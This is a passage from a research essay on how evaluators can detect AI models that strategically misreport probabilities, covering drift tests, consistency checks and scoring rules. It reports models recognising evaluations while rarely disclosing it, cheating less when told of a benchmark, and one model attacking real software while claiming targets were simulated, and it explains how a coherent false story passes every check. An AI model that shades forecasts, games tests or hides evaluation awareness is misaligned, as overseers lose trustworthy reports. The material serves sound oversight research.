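The chatbot rarely had a chance to persuade participants about basic income. Four in ten participants in the hidden group never saw it mention the subject, even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about the economy. The lack of opportunities doesn't fully explain the result, because participants whose earlier conversations had offered more openings received more than twice as many persuasive messages, but their views changed no more. Participants in the hidden group were also slightly more likely to think the chatbot was trying to persuade them.

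These results are only partly reassuring for an evaluator who asks a model for a forecast every Monday. The evaluator raises the subject and reads the whole answer, so this exchange is more like the open conversation than a passing remark in a chat about something else. The experiment also did not test whether a model can lead someone to a number in small steps, because the chatbot argued for a position without giving a series of probabilities.

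### Tying drift to a motive

None of these studies followed a model's probability for one question over time. The rounds in the confidence game involved different tasks, and the models in the cheap-talk test sent one message about each number. Asad and colleagues asked about an answer a second time but did not add evidence or track a series. Velez and colleagues took weekly measurements, but of people's attitudes. The studies that measured drift in models' reports gave the models nothing to gain. So none of these studies shows that an incentive makes a model's probabilities drift.

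Researchers could test this by combining the two kinds of study. An evaluator would run several copies of a model on the same question, give them identical evidence every Monday and randomly assign what depends on their forecasts. For the programming test, the results might look like this if the model shades its early reports and gives up the distortion as the test approaches:

| Consequence of a high forecast | First report | Sixth report | Average revision |
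|---|---|---|---|
| New restrictions on the model | 20% | 40% | +4 points |
| None | 38% | 40% | +0.4 points |
| Early release of the model | 55% | 40% | −3 points |

All the copies saw the same evidence, so a mistaken starting probability or a habit of overreacting should affect them equally on average. Random assignment lets the evaluator subtract that ordinary drift. If mₜ is again the distortion in week t, and there is none when nothing is at stake, then

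average revision with a stake − average revision without one = average change in mₜ

In the table, the threat of restrictions accounts for 3.6 of the 4 points of drift per week. The drift also changes direction when the incentive does, which poor reasoning alone would not explain. The evaluator should compare the reports themselves as well as the revisions, because a constant offset would change the first report without changing the revisions.

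Using the same questions in every group also makes the test more sensitive. Suppose a stake adds 2 points to the average revision, and revisions have a standard deviation of 8 points. With unrelated questions in the two groups, the evaluator needs about 251 revisions in each for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. If the copies answer the same questions and their revisions have a correlation of 0.75, the difference within each pair has a standard deviation of 8 × √(2 × 0.25), or about 5.7 points, and about 63 pairs are enough.

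The evaluator can also tell some copies of the model that the reader thinks the chance is 15%, and others that the reader thinks it is 65%. A model that is leading its reader to 40% in small steps would start near the reader's view and move away from it, rising in the first group and falling in the second. A model that flatters the reader would move toward the reader's view or stay there. An honest model might treat the reader's opinion as evidence and adjust its first report, but it would have no reason to keep moving in a predictable direction afterwards.

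Some stakes also change the honest answer. If a high forecast leads to a review, and the review might delay the test or change the system, the forecast affects the chance of a pass. The evaluator therefore needs questions whose outcomes don't depend on the forecast. The evaluator should also write down the expected direction for each group before collecting any reports. Someone who looks afterwards for any of ten unrelated patterns, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, has about a 40% chance of finding at least one by luck.

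An evaluator can also test for exaggeration by asking for the probability just before and just after the user makes a final decision, with no new evidence in between. An agent that exaggerates to get hired gains nothing by continuing after the decision, unless it wants to protect its reputation, so its stated probability should fall. A ten-point fall would be hard to attribute to slow updating, especially if copies with no fee at stake did not show it.

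A model's bets could serve as a second measure of its credence. A model that says 20% but bets as if the chance were 40% may be misstating its credence. However, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, found large gaps between stated probabilities and bets when the models had no reason to misreport. They asked seven models for probabilities on forecasting questions, then showed them market prices and asked them to bet. Even in the best case, a model bet on the side implied by its stated probability only 79% of the time. The bets were more consistent with each other. Each model chose the same side under two different payoff rules about 85% to 90% of the time.

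A gap between reports and bets is, by itself, weak evidence of strategic misreporting. The evaluator should check whether the gap grows when something is at stake for the model. If bets contradict reports on 30% of questions without a stake and 55% of questions with one, the stake accounts for only the extra 25 percentage points. This test also requires the model to believe that its bets won't affect the restrictions or the release. Otherwise, it has the same reason to distort its bets as its reports.

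### How much an alarm proves

When a drift test flags a reporter, that can be much weaker evidence of strategic misreporting than the test's detection rate suggests. Suppose 5% of reporters are strategic, and the test flags 60% of them and 30% of honest reporters. Out of 1,000 reporters, it would flag 30 of the 50 strategic ones and 285 of the 950 honest ones. Only 30 of the 315 flagged reporters, or 9.5%, would be strategic.

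Cutting the alarm rate for honest reporters to 5% leaves 47.5 false alarms on average and raises the chance that an alarm is correct to 30/77.5, or 39%. The test still misses 20 of the 50 strategic reporters, and a reporter that passes has about a 2% chance of being strategic.

The false-alarm rate could easily be higher than 30%. He and colleagues found significant drift in 33 of 36 set-ups without an incentive. If honest reporters tested positive that often, a positive result would raise the probability of strategic misreporting only from 5% to 5.4%, even if the test caught every strategic reporter. Comparing copies with and without an incentive should help a great deal, because it removes the drift that both share.

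A second alarm adds to the evidence if honest models don't tend to set off both. With the better test, each independent alarm multiplies the odds of strategic misreporting by 60/5, or 12, so two would raise the chance from 5% to 88%. Running the same test twice wouldn't give independent alarms, because an honest model with an unusual habit would probably fail both times. An evaluator could bring the two tests closer to independence by reversing the incentive in the second and requiring the drift to reverse as well.

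### When the model suspects a test

Even a well-designed comparison can fail if the model recognises it as a test. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) reported that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor were weakening. According to IAPS, the Institute's earlier testing found that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. An evaluator who relied on the model to mention its suspicion would nearly always miss it. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the American level within a few months.

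Suppose strategic models recognise 80% of tests and report honestly in those, setting off the alarm in only 5% of them. The better test's detection rate then falls from 60% to 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 5%, or 16%. Only 14% of alarms are correct, down from 39%, and 42 of the 50 strategic reporters pass.

Suspecting that it is being tested can change what a model does as well as what it says. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small, tentative experiment in which two models were given a task they could cheat on. Adding one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but cut the earlier Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%.

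Anthropic's review of Claude Mythos 5.2 linked the model's awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts. But as cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the company did not report the size or direction of the effect. On one test, a model might report more honestly because it thinks someone is checking, while on another it might exaggerate because it thinks the exercise calls for a scheming character.

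The groups might also differ because a prompt that threatens new restrictions sounds more like a test than one with no consequences. Copies that see the threat might then behave differently because they suspect a test rather than because they want to avoid restrictions. To prevent this, the evaluator can mention the restrictions to every copy but tell some that the decision depends on their forecast and others that it has already been made. The evaluator can also add a line about testing to half of the prompts in each group and see whether the effect of the stake gets smaller.

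Evaluators should keep investigating even when a model claims it was only in a test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people's software during a security evaluation. In replications, the model often reasoned on invalid grounds that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Evaluators could reasonably do the same when a model shades a forecast and calls the situation a test.

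## What do consistency checks add?

A model that always states 15 points less than its credence shows no predictable drift, but a *consistency check* may still expose it. The evaluator asks several questions at the same time, chosen so that the laws of probability connect the answers, and looks for answers that can't all be right. The evaluator doesn't need to ask again later or know the outcome.

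### The main checks

Each row of the table gives a rule and some answers that break it. The questions concern an AI system that is about to take a programming test.

| Check | Rule | Answers that break the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 55% that the system will pass, 55% that it will fail |
| Paraphrase | The same event has the same probability in any wording | 40% that it will "pass", 50% that it will "reach the pass mark" |
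| Implication | If A guarantees B, then P(A) ≤ P(B) | 30% that it will score above 90, 25% that it will score above 80 |
| And/or | P(A) + P(B) = P(A and B) + P(A or B) | 40% for this test, 30% for a second one, 20% for both, 60% for at least one |
| Conditional probability | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 40% that it will pass, 50% that its developer will release it if it passes, 30% for both |
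| Later deadline | P(by June) ≤ P(by December) | 35% that it will pass by June, 30% by December |

An evaluator could make a guaranteed profit from the answers in the first row by selling the model two tickets, one that pays $1 if the system passes and one that pays $1 if it fails. The model gave each claim 55%, so it would pay 55 cents per ticket, or $1.10 in total. Exactly one ticket pays out, so the model would get $1 back and lose 10 cents. If it had given each claim 45%, the evaluator could buy both tickets from it for 90 cents and again make 10 cents.

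In the 1930s, Bruno de Finetti proved that such a sure loss is possible exactly when no probability distribution fits all the answers. Andrews (2026) points out in *Revealed Rationality* that searching for a sure loss is therefore a complete test. If no combination of bets guarantees a loss, the same answers will pass every other test of coherence.

These checks can expose the model that subtracts 15 points. Suppose its credences are 70% that the system will pass the programming test, 60% that it will pass a security test and 50% that it will pass both. Its credence that the system will pass the security test if it passes the programming test is therefore 50/70, or 71.4%. After the subtraction, the model states 55% for programming, 56.4% for security given programming, and 35% for both. These numbers are inconsistent, because 55% of 56.4% is 31%, not 35%. The and/or rule would miss this offset,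 because subtracting 15 points from all four of its numbers takes 30 points off each side.

### Evaluators who know less than the model

In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) proposed this approach for AI systems that may be better at a task than their evaluators. They first tested Leela Chess Zero, which plays chess far better than any human. When a position has no pawns and castling is no longer possible, rotating the board cannot change who is winning. Yet rotating or mirroring a position sometimes changed the program's estimate of a player's winning chances by up to 69%. A beginner can tell that at least one of the two estimates is wrong, but not which one.

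They then asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to forecast events years away, and scored each violation from 0 to 1. GPT-4's violations exceeded 0.2 on 11% of negation checks, 13% of paraphrase checks and 59% of checks on conditional probabilities. They also exceeded 0.2 on 16% of checks that asked for forecasts, at different dates, of a quantity that can only move one way, such as how many people will have climbed Mount Everest. Random variation between answers explained less than a fifth of the large paraphrase violations.

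When Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite, large negation violations fell from 11% to 3%, but large paraphrase violations rose from 13% to 17%. The model got better at one check without becoming more consistent in general.

### Ten checks on forecasting models

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, built an automated version with ten checks. They started with 242 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and 1,000 that a language model had written from news articles. The outcomes were all known by then, but only became known after the tested models' training data ended. A language model wrote the related questions, such as the opposite of a single question, or whether both events in a pair would happen. To avoid unrelated pairs, such as SpaceX's value and Sri Lanka's rice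 harvest, a model rated how relevant the questions were to each other. Another step rejected sets with faulty logic. Most of the forecasting models were then tested on about 5,000 sets, answering each question separately.

To compare violations of different rules, Paleka and colleagues used two measures. The *arbitrage measure* imagines a trader in a market whose starting prices are the model's probabilities, and calculates the largest profit the trader can guarantee. If the model gives a claim probability a and its negation probability b, this is

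−2 ln[√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)]

For answers of 55% and 55%, the result is 0.01005, just above Paleka and colleagues' failure threshold of 0.01. This is less than the 10 cents from the two tickets because each purchase moves the price against the trader. Answers of 89% and 1% also add up to ten points away from 100%, but they score 0.057. The measure is stricter near 0% and 100% because ten points change the odds much more there.

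The *frequentist measure* compares the model's answers with those of a hypothetical forecaster, honest but noisy, that simulates the future n times and reports how often the event happens. It counts how many standard deviations separate the model's answers from what this forecaster would typically give, then divides by √n so that the result doesn't depend on n. With 100 fresh simulations for each question, the forecaster's total for a claim and its negation would have a standard deviation of about 7 points. A total of 110% from the model is about 1.4 standard deviations too high, so the measure is 1.4/√100, or 0.14.

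Contradictions were common. OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, failed the negation check on more than half of the sets by either measure. The next table shows how strongly arbitrage violations correlated with Brier scores across the models. A positive correlation means that less consistent models tended to make less accurate forecasts.

| Check | Forecasting-site questions | News questions |
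|---|---|---|
| Conditional probability | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Implication | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| And/or | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| All ten checks | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The frequentist measure gave higher overall correlations, 0.85 and 0.66. Some of the correlation must reflect general ability, since better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. But error rates on a broad exam of academic knowledge correlated less strongly with the Brier scores, at 0.55 and 0.38. All these figures are rough because there were so few models.

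Paleka and colleagues also altered a forecaster to remove its contradictions. Before answering, their *ArbitrageForecaster* generates a related question, puts both to GPT-4o mini and replaces the two answers with the consistent pair that the trader would choose. If GPT-4o mini gives 70% to a claim and 40% to a paraphrase of it, the altered forecaster states 55.5%. Applying the correction up to four times made the forecaster steadily more consistent on the check it was correcting for, but did not reliably improve its results on the other checks or its accuracy.

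Removing a contradiction makes a model's stated probabilities consistent, but it may not bring them closer to the truth or to what the model believes. For example, a forecaster that answers 50% to every question passes the negation and paraphrase checks.

### Later tests, and training on the checks

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, looked for every contradiction within a set of answers. They divided a stock's next-day return into four ranges and asked about all 14 events these can form, each in a separate session. In one case, a model gave 40% to a small fall, 38.33% to a small rise and 81.67% to one or the other, although the first two add up to only 78.33%. If a ticket pays $1 when its event happens, a trader who bought a third of a ticket on each of the first two and sold a third of a ticket on the combined event would make a certain profit of 1.1 cents.

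Across 15 models, the average guaranteed profit per $1 ticket traded ranged from 0.2 cents for GPT-OSS-120B to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. The ranking by coherence was close to the ranking by accuracy, with a correlation of 0.91. GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer in all five repeats 95% of the time, so its contradictions were not mostly noise.

Irrelevant remarks, such as a note that the user had about 10% of their savings in the company, made GPT-OSS-120B less coherent even though the model had nothing to gain. An evaluator who compares prompts with and without a stake should therefore expect that mentioning the stake will by itself cause some extra contradictions. This is another reason to mention the consequences to every copy of the model.

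Developers can also train models to pass consistency checks. Andrews proposes using the size of the sure loss as a training penalty, which can be calculated without knowing outcomes. He also reports that when Chandak and colleagues trained forecasters on real outcomes in 2025, arbitrage violations fell on the benchmark by Paleka and colleagues, even though the training didn't target them. Lee and colleagues proposed extra rewards for consistency the same year. Andrews warns that a coherent model could still have terrible beliefs. Penalizing incoherence would also train a misreporting model to misreport coherently.

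### Asking for next month's number

One of the ten checks by Paleka and colleagues applies the law of total probability to a piece of news. For example, they might ask a model how likely the space industry is to earn over $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027, and how likely the Democrats are to win the House of Representatives in 2026. They would also ask for the chance of the first event if the Democrats win and if they don't. The overall chance of the first event must equal the average of those two answers, weighted by how likely the Democrats are to win or not. By the arbitrage measure, o1-mini failed this check on nearly half of the question sets.

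An evaluator can make the check more relevant to drift by asking the model, "What probability do you expect to state next month, on average?" A coherent reporter would answer with the probability it states now. Suppose the model that raised its forecast for the programming test from 20% to 40% had planned the increase. In the first week, it states 20% but already intends to state 36% four weeks later. If it admits this, the evaluator will ask why it doesn't say 36% now. If it says it expects to stay at 20%, it has made a second false statement.

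The evaluator can check the model's prediction of its next report in a month, when the model gives that report, even if the test itself is much further away. If the model predicts an average of 20% across fifty questions and then states an average of 36%, its predictions of its own reports were wrong. It might have been honestly mistaken about the coming evidence, but a claim that it had expected the rise would contradict its earlier predictions.

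The evaluator must ask for the average of the reports the model might make next month, because an honest reporter's most likely next report can differ from that average, as in the example of the server that will probably keep running. The evaluator can also ask the model to list those possible reports and say how likely each one is.

Asking for these details makes the planned climb harder to hide. The model could claim a 56% chance of stating 36% next month and a 44% chance of stating zero, which averages 20%. But the evaluator can ask what news would make the forecast fall to zero, and watch for it. If the model claimed the same odds on ten unrelated questions and no such news came for any of them, either the odds were false or something with a 0.3% chance had happened.

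A model can pass the basic version of the check without any foresight by repeating its current probability. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* notes the same weakness in its own requirement, which an estimator could meet "by fiat" if it treated questions about its later estimates as a special case. The check can also miss a model that shades each report to please whoever is asking, because without a plan to change its reports, the model may sincerely expect no change.

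Forgetting matters here too, because an honest model may predict that a later copy without today's evidence will report a different probability. The evaluator should therefore ask the model what probability it would report next month if it still had all of that evidence, and then make sure the later copy has it.

Nobody seems to have published a test of this check on language models. In the closest experiment, Kim and colleagues recorded a model's probabilities as it answered the same question repeatedly, but they didn't ask the model to predict those probabilities.

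There is indirect evidence that models are bad at foreseeing their own reasoning. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber and colleagues, 2026) asked small models which factual questions their forecasts of a basketball game would disagree about, then compared the predictions with the actual disagreements. The researchers pooled the two lists and grouped items that meant the same thing. Only 13% of the groups contained items from both lists, compared with 39% when the labels marking each item's list were shuffled at random. A model can give the right average without knowing which issues will matter. But its account of what might change its mind could easily be wrong, so a mistaken account is weak evidence of lying.

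### A false story that passes every check

A model can pass all these checks by inventing a complete set of probabilities and answering every question from it. For example, a model could do this to hide how likely a system is to pass the programming and security tests.

| Result | Credence | Stated probability |
|---|---|---|
| Passes both tests | 50% | 10% |
| Passes only the programming test | 20% | 20% |
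| Passes only the security test | 10% | 10% |
| Passes neither test | 20% | 60% |

The model will state a 30% chance of passing the programming test, 20% for the security test, 10% for both and 40% for at least one. The and/or rule holds because 30 + 20 = 10 + 40. The conditional rule holds too, because the stated chance of passing security after passing programming is one third, and a third of 30% is 10%. The model will raise its programming forecast to 50% if the system passes the security test and lower it to 25% if the system fails. These two forecasts average 30% when weighted by the stated 20% and 80% chances of passing and failing security, so the model also passes the check on its expected future report.

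Any numbers in the last column would work, as long as none is negative and they add up to 100%. Andrews and Sarkar give the extreme case of a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%, a belief that is absurd but perfectly coherent.

### Is a coherent lie expensive?

Fluri and colleagues suggested that consistency checks could help detect lies, assuming that it is easier to be consistent when telling the truth. A complete probability distribution over ten yes-or-no claims needs 1,023 separate numbers, and one over twenty claims needs more than a million. This alone does not make lying harder, because an honest reporter faces the same number of combinations.

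A model can also lie consistently by choosing one false premise, such as "the system has a serious hidden flaw", and answering every question as if it were true. If its original probabilities were coherent, its probabilities conditional on that premise will be too. A model that reasons well about hypothetical cases would therefore need little extra effort to lie this way.

Separate conversations make this harder, because the copies of the model have to choose the same premise without consulting one another. One copy might pretend that the system runs out of memory, while another pretends that it is too slow. Both could state 30% for the programming test. But if the evaluator asks for the chance of passing with twice the memory, the first should raise its answer a lot and the second hardly at all.

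Honest copies of a model also contradict one another. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) asked three models sets of related forecasting questions. Answers given in separate conversations broke consistency rules in more than half of cases for almost every combination of model and rule. When a model answered all the related questions in one conversation, violations fell sharply, to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and one case in 30 for Gemma 4 31B. Andrews and Sarkar likewise found almost no incoherence in GPT-OSS-120B when they asked about all 14 events at once.

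An evaluator who wants to make lying difficult should therefore ask in separate conversations, but honest models also fail most often there. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) points out that someone can truthfully hold beliefs that are not fully consistent. As with drift, the evaluator should compare the model's violation rates with and without a stake. If the stake raises the rate from 50% to 60%, the evaluator needs nearly 400 sets of questions in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the increase. If it raises the rate from 5% to 15%, about 140 in each group are enough.

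Those lower rates may become normal. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) finds that contradictory answers are much less common in the most capable models. This would make careless lies easier to notice, but the same models are probably also better at lying consistently. I would rely more on questions where the evaluator can soon check the false answer against a fact. In the table, the model gives a 20% chance of passing a security test when it believes the chance is 60%. If the evaluator runs that test on many such systems, the results can show that 20% was too low, even if the model's answers are coherent.

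## Can scoring rules make honest reporting the best policy?

If outcomes can expose a false forecast, the evaluator can also penalize the reporter for it. A *scoring rule* sets a reward or penalty for every combination of stated probability and outcome. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (2021) calls a rule strictly proper if stating one's credence always gives a better expected score than stating anything else.

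### Why the Brier score rewards honesty

Let c be the reporter's credence and p its report. Under the Brier score, the penalty is (1 − p)² if the event happens and p² if it doesn't, so the reporter expects a penalty of

c(1 − p)² + (1 − c)p² = (p − c)² + c(1 − c)

The reporter can't change the last term, which measures its uncertainty about the question. The first term is zero if p = c and positive otherwise, so the reporter minimizes its expected penalty by stating its credence. With a credence of 40%, the expected penalty is 0.24 for reporting 40% and 0.25 for reporting 50%.

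Some natural-looking rules don't make honest reporting the best policy. Under the linear score, the reporter's score is the probability it gave to the actual outcome. If its credence in an event is 60% and it states a probability of p, its expected score is 0.6p + 0.4(1 − p), or 0.4 + 0.2p, so it does best by stating 100%. *Forecasting* (2020) notes that this rule is still in common use.

*Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (2024) shows that an informed expert can also pass calibration tests with forecasts that are less informative than the truth, but the Brier score penalises this. An expert whose credence is 80% on half of the questions and 20% on the rest will average 0.16 by reporting honestly and 0.25 by reporting 50% on all of them.

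The evaluator can score each report in a series against the final outcome and add up the penalties. Each report affects only its own penalty, so the reporter does best by stating its credence every week. A coherent reporter's credences are a martingale, meaning that it expects no change in them on average, so the rule rewards reports that the reporter cannot expect to drift.

If the model that forecast the programming test had a credence of 40% all along, its climb from 20% over six reports raised its expected total penalty by about 6%, from 1.44 to 1.532. If the evaluator had scored only the last report, the climb would have added no penalty.

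The reporter must also care equally about penalties whenever they arrive. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) quotes a top forecaster on a question that could resolve "yes" soon but "no" only after about five years. The forecaster expected a lot of points for an early "yes" and wrote that by the later date "I wouldn't care about my Foretell predictions".

Suppose such a forecaster has a credence of 20% and gives a penalty years away a quarter of its normal weight. The expected penalty becomes 0.2(1 − p)² + 0.25 × 0.8p², which is lowest at a report of 50%. As the deadline approaches, the forecaster will give more weight to the penalty for a "no", and the report will fall toward the credence. This adds to the ordinary decline in the credence itself as time runs out.

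### Adding an outside interest

A reporter may also gain from the forecast itself. Suppose it loses w times its squared error and gains k for each unit of reported probability, perhaps because a high forecast makes an early release more likely. It then chooses p to maximise

kp − w(p − c)²

Raising the report a little further gains k per unit and costs 2w(p − c) per unit. The two are equal at

p = c + k/(2w)

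With w = 1 and k = 0.2, the reporter inflates every probability by 0.10, or ten points. Even a tiny interest causes some inflation, because the scoring rule barely penalizes a small lie. In this example, inflating the report by one point gains 0.002 and adds a penalty of only 0.0001.

The credence doesn't appear in the inflation term, so a fixed interest produces a constant offset, which the revisions don't reveal.

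If the interest changes, the revisions drift by (kₜ₊₁ − kₜ)/(2w) on average. Suppose w = 1 and k grows in equal weekly steps from 0.04 to 0.24 over the six weeks before a release decision. The inflation grows from 2 points to 12, so the reports rise by 2 points a week. Reports also rise when an interest in low forecasts fades. With the same w, the model that began 20 points too low behaved as if k were −0.4 at first and zero by the sixth week.

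Raising the penalty reduces the inflation but never removes it. With k = 0.2, making w ten times larger cuts the inflation from ten points to one. An evaluator who doesn't know k can still work out the model's credence by asking two copies the same question with different penalties. If one copy reports 50% with w = 1 and the other reports 45% with w = 2, the five-point drop is half the first copy's inflation, because doubling the penalty halves the inflation. The first copy's report was therefore ten points too high, and the credence is 40%.

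In other cases, the reporter cares about a decision based on its forecast rather than the exact number. Suppose a developer releases a system if the forecast is at least 50%, and the reporter values the release at 0.01. With w = 1, the reporter will round any credence between 40% and 50% up to 50%, because shifting its report by 10 percentage points lowers its expected score by 0.10² = 0.01. These reports drift predictably. If the reporter's credence is 42% and is equally likely to move to 34% or 50% by next week, it reports 50% now, but its report next week will average 42%.

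*Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) proposes paying an expert a proper score minus whatever the expert gains from the decision. In one example, a mayor will move a ceremony from the park to a banquet hall if rain is likely enough, and the weather forecaster, a relative of the hall's owner, would get a $200 kickback for the move. The mayor can deduct $200 from the forecaster's pay if the ceremony moves, so the forecaster has no reason to exaggerate the chance of rain.

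The mayor has to know about the $200. If the mayor knows the forecaster's gain from each decision only to within a range of width δ, and always deducts the lower end, a lie can gain the forecaster at most δ. Under the Brier score, a lie larger than √(δ/w) loses the forecaster more than it gains. With w = 1, that leaves room for lies of up to 10 points if δ = 0.01 and up to 30 points if δ = 0.09. Boutilier points out that the temptation is greatest near the mayor's threshold, where a wrong choice does the mayor little harm. But an evaluator who knows nothing about an AI model's goals can't put a useful limit on δ.

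Ordinary users can't set a scoring rule. In the confidence game, the agent earns its fee whether or not it succeeds. Arghal and colleagues calculated that the language model's misreporting would eliminate 68% of the gains from delegating tasks to it. About 71% of that loss came from information missing from its reports, which even a user who understood its strategy couldn't recover.

### Paying for revisions

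An evaluator can reward each report for improving on the previous one, instead of scoring it separately. Under the *market scoring rule*, devised by the economist Robin Hanson, anyone may change the current probability. Once the outcome is known, they receive the score of their new number minus the score of the old one. With the Brier score, someone who raises a forecast from 40% to 60% gains 0.20 if the event happens and loses 0.20 if it doesn't.

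*Gaming Prediction Markets* (Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2010) uses the fact that when each report is scored by its improvement on the previous one, two consecutive moves earn the same total as one move from the starting point to the end point. A lone reporter whose forecasts nobody else changes therefore loses nothing by planning a gradual climb. Going from 20% to 40% in five steps earns exactly as much as going there at once. An evaluator who wants every report to be honest should add up the scores themselves instead of the improvements.

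The incentives change if the audience learns new information between reports. Ban, Azar and Mansour (2017), in *The Strategy of Experts for Repeated Predictions*, consider an expert who forecasts a quantity such as a commodity price. The expert is paid using the *logarithmic score*, which is based on the logarithm of the probability (or probability density) that the forecast gave to the actual outcome. The expert could mislead the market first and then collect a reward for correcting it.

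In Ban and colleagues' model, an expert who lies and later corrects the lie recovers only part of the reward lost by lying. The fraction recovered equals the market's variance just before the correction divided by its variance just after the lie. Suppose the expert knows half of what the market is uncertain about and reports ten days before the outcome, then again five days later. The ratio is two thirds, so the expert doesn't recover the remaining third of the loss. Public news has partly corrected the lie by then, and the expert can't collect a reward for that part of the correction. Ban and colleagues conclude that the expert should update truthfully at every opportunity.

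This result assumes that the market's information follows a random walk with normally distributed steps and that the forecasting dates are fixed. An expert who gets another turn only after disagreeing with the market might exaggerate to get one. Ban and colleagues also warn that the result may not hold for yes-or-no questions, where changing the probability also changes the variance.

They give an example in which the first forecast should be false. Suppose the true price is 100, and every signal is either 103 or 97. The expert gets one signal, the market gets one, and then the expert gets another. Anyone who sees both 103 and 97 can average them and learn the price. If the expert reveals the first signal, there is a 50% chance that the market will work out the price itself. An expert who hides it has a 75% chance of being able to announce the exact price later.

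### Bluffing among several traders

Chen and colleagues find similar bluffing when several traders take turns. In one example, Alice and Bob each toss a fair coin in private, then forecast the probability that both coins landed heads. The probability starts at 25%, and Alice forecasts first, then Bob, then Alice again. The payments use the natural logarithm.

If Alice has tails, she knows the answer is no, and she gains 0.288 by moving the probability to 0%. She could instead bluff by moving it to 50%, as she would if she had heads, and lose 0.405. Half the time, Bob will have heads and raise it to 75%, and Alice will gain 1.386 by correcting it to 0%. If Bob has tails, he will move it to 0%, and Alice will gain nothing more. On average, bluffing gains her 0.288, the same as reporting honestly.

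Bob stops at 75% because he expects Alice to bluff a third of the time when she has tails. If he trusted her completely, he would go to 100%, and she would always want to bluff. If he expected her to bluff every time, she would do better to tell the truth. Chen and colleagues prove that this mix of bluffing and truth-telling is an equilibrium when Alice can only tell the truth or act as if she has heads.

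The bluff makes the market's probability drift. After Alice's first move, the probability averages 33.3% instead of 25%, and whenever she moves it to 50%, Bob's next move lowers it to 37.5% on average. If Alice could commit to saying nothing until Bob had spoken, she would earn more, 0.347 instead of 0.288, and there would be no drift.

Truthful betting is the only equilibrium if the traders' private signals are independent of each other once the answer is known. Suppose the question is whether a factory used good materials, and each trader knows whether one of the factory's products broke within a month. The chance of a break is 1% with good materials and 10% with bad ones. Each trader's information partly duplicates the others', so waiting lets someone else collect the reward. In the coin game, by contrast, neither trader can infer anything about the other's information from their own,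 but the two pieces together determine the answer.

Evaluators should therefore expect some bluffing when they give several AI models different information and reward them for improving a shared forecast. Chen and colleagues propose smaller rewards for later changes to the forecast. In their model, this makes the market's probability converge on the one that all the information supports.

### Judging forecasters by their revisions

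Rewarding forecasters for a good pattern of revisions can also distort their reports. Deb, Pai and Said (2018), in *Evaluating Strategic Forecasters*, imagine a politician deciding whether to hire an election forecaster, who may be good or bad. Both kinds receive a series of clues about who will win, but the good forecaster's clues are more accurate and so agree with one another more often. Consistency would be evidence of skill if the politician could see the clues, but the politician sees only the forecaster's reports, and a bad forecaster can report consistent clues too.

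The best fixed hiring rule in this model does not use the pattern. The politician picks one date, asks the forecaster who will win, and hires the forecaster if the answer turns out to be right. Suppose a good forecaster's clues are each right 80% of the time and a bad forecaster's 60%, and both predict the outcome that most of their clues suggest.

| Clues before the prediction | Good forecaster is right | Bad forecaster is right | Difference |
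|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 60.0% | 20.0 points |
| 3 | 89.6% | 64.8% | 24.8 points |
| 5 | 94.2% | 68.3% | 26.0 points |
| 7 | 96.7% | 71.0% | 25.6 points |
| 25 | Almost 100% | 84.6% | 15.3 points |

The politician should ask for a prediction right after the fifth clue, because the bad forecaster starts to catch up after that. A forecaster who wants the job has no reason to lie then, since naming the more likely winner gives the best chance of being right.

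The politician can sometimes do better by hiring partly at random. With only three clues, the forecaster could answer after the second or the third. A correct early answer would guarantee the job, and a correct late one would give an 83% chance. If the first two clues conflict, a bad forecaster has a 50% chance of getting the job whether they answer early or wait, but a good one improves their chance by waiting.

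The proposal works for choosing between forecasters when there are two possible outcomes. It is less useful to an evaluator who needs an honest probability every week, because only the reports used to choose a forecaster have consequences. It also gives a reason to keep drift tests out of the reward, since forecasters might respond by not updating at all, as Christiano feared.

### When a forecast changes the outcome

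The proof that honest reporting minimizes the expected Brier penalty assumes that the report doesn't affect the event. Suppose a published forecast that a product will succeed attracts customers, so that the true chance of success is 30% plus half the forecast. Only a forecast of 60% equals the chance of success it produces. The expected penalty for a forecast p is 0.30 − 0.1p, which is 0.24 at 60% and 0.20 at 100%. A forecaster who cares only about the score will therefore state 100%, even though the product will then have an 80% chance of success.

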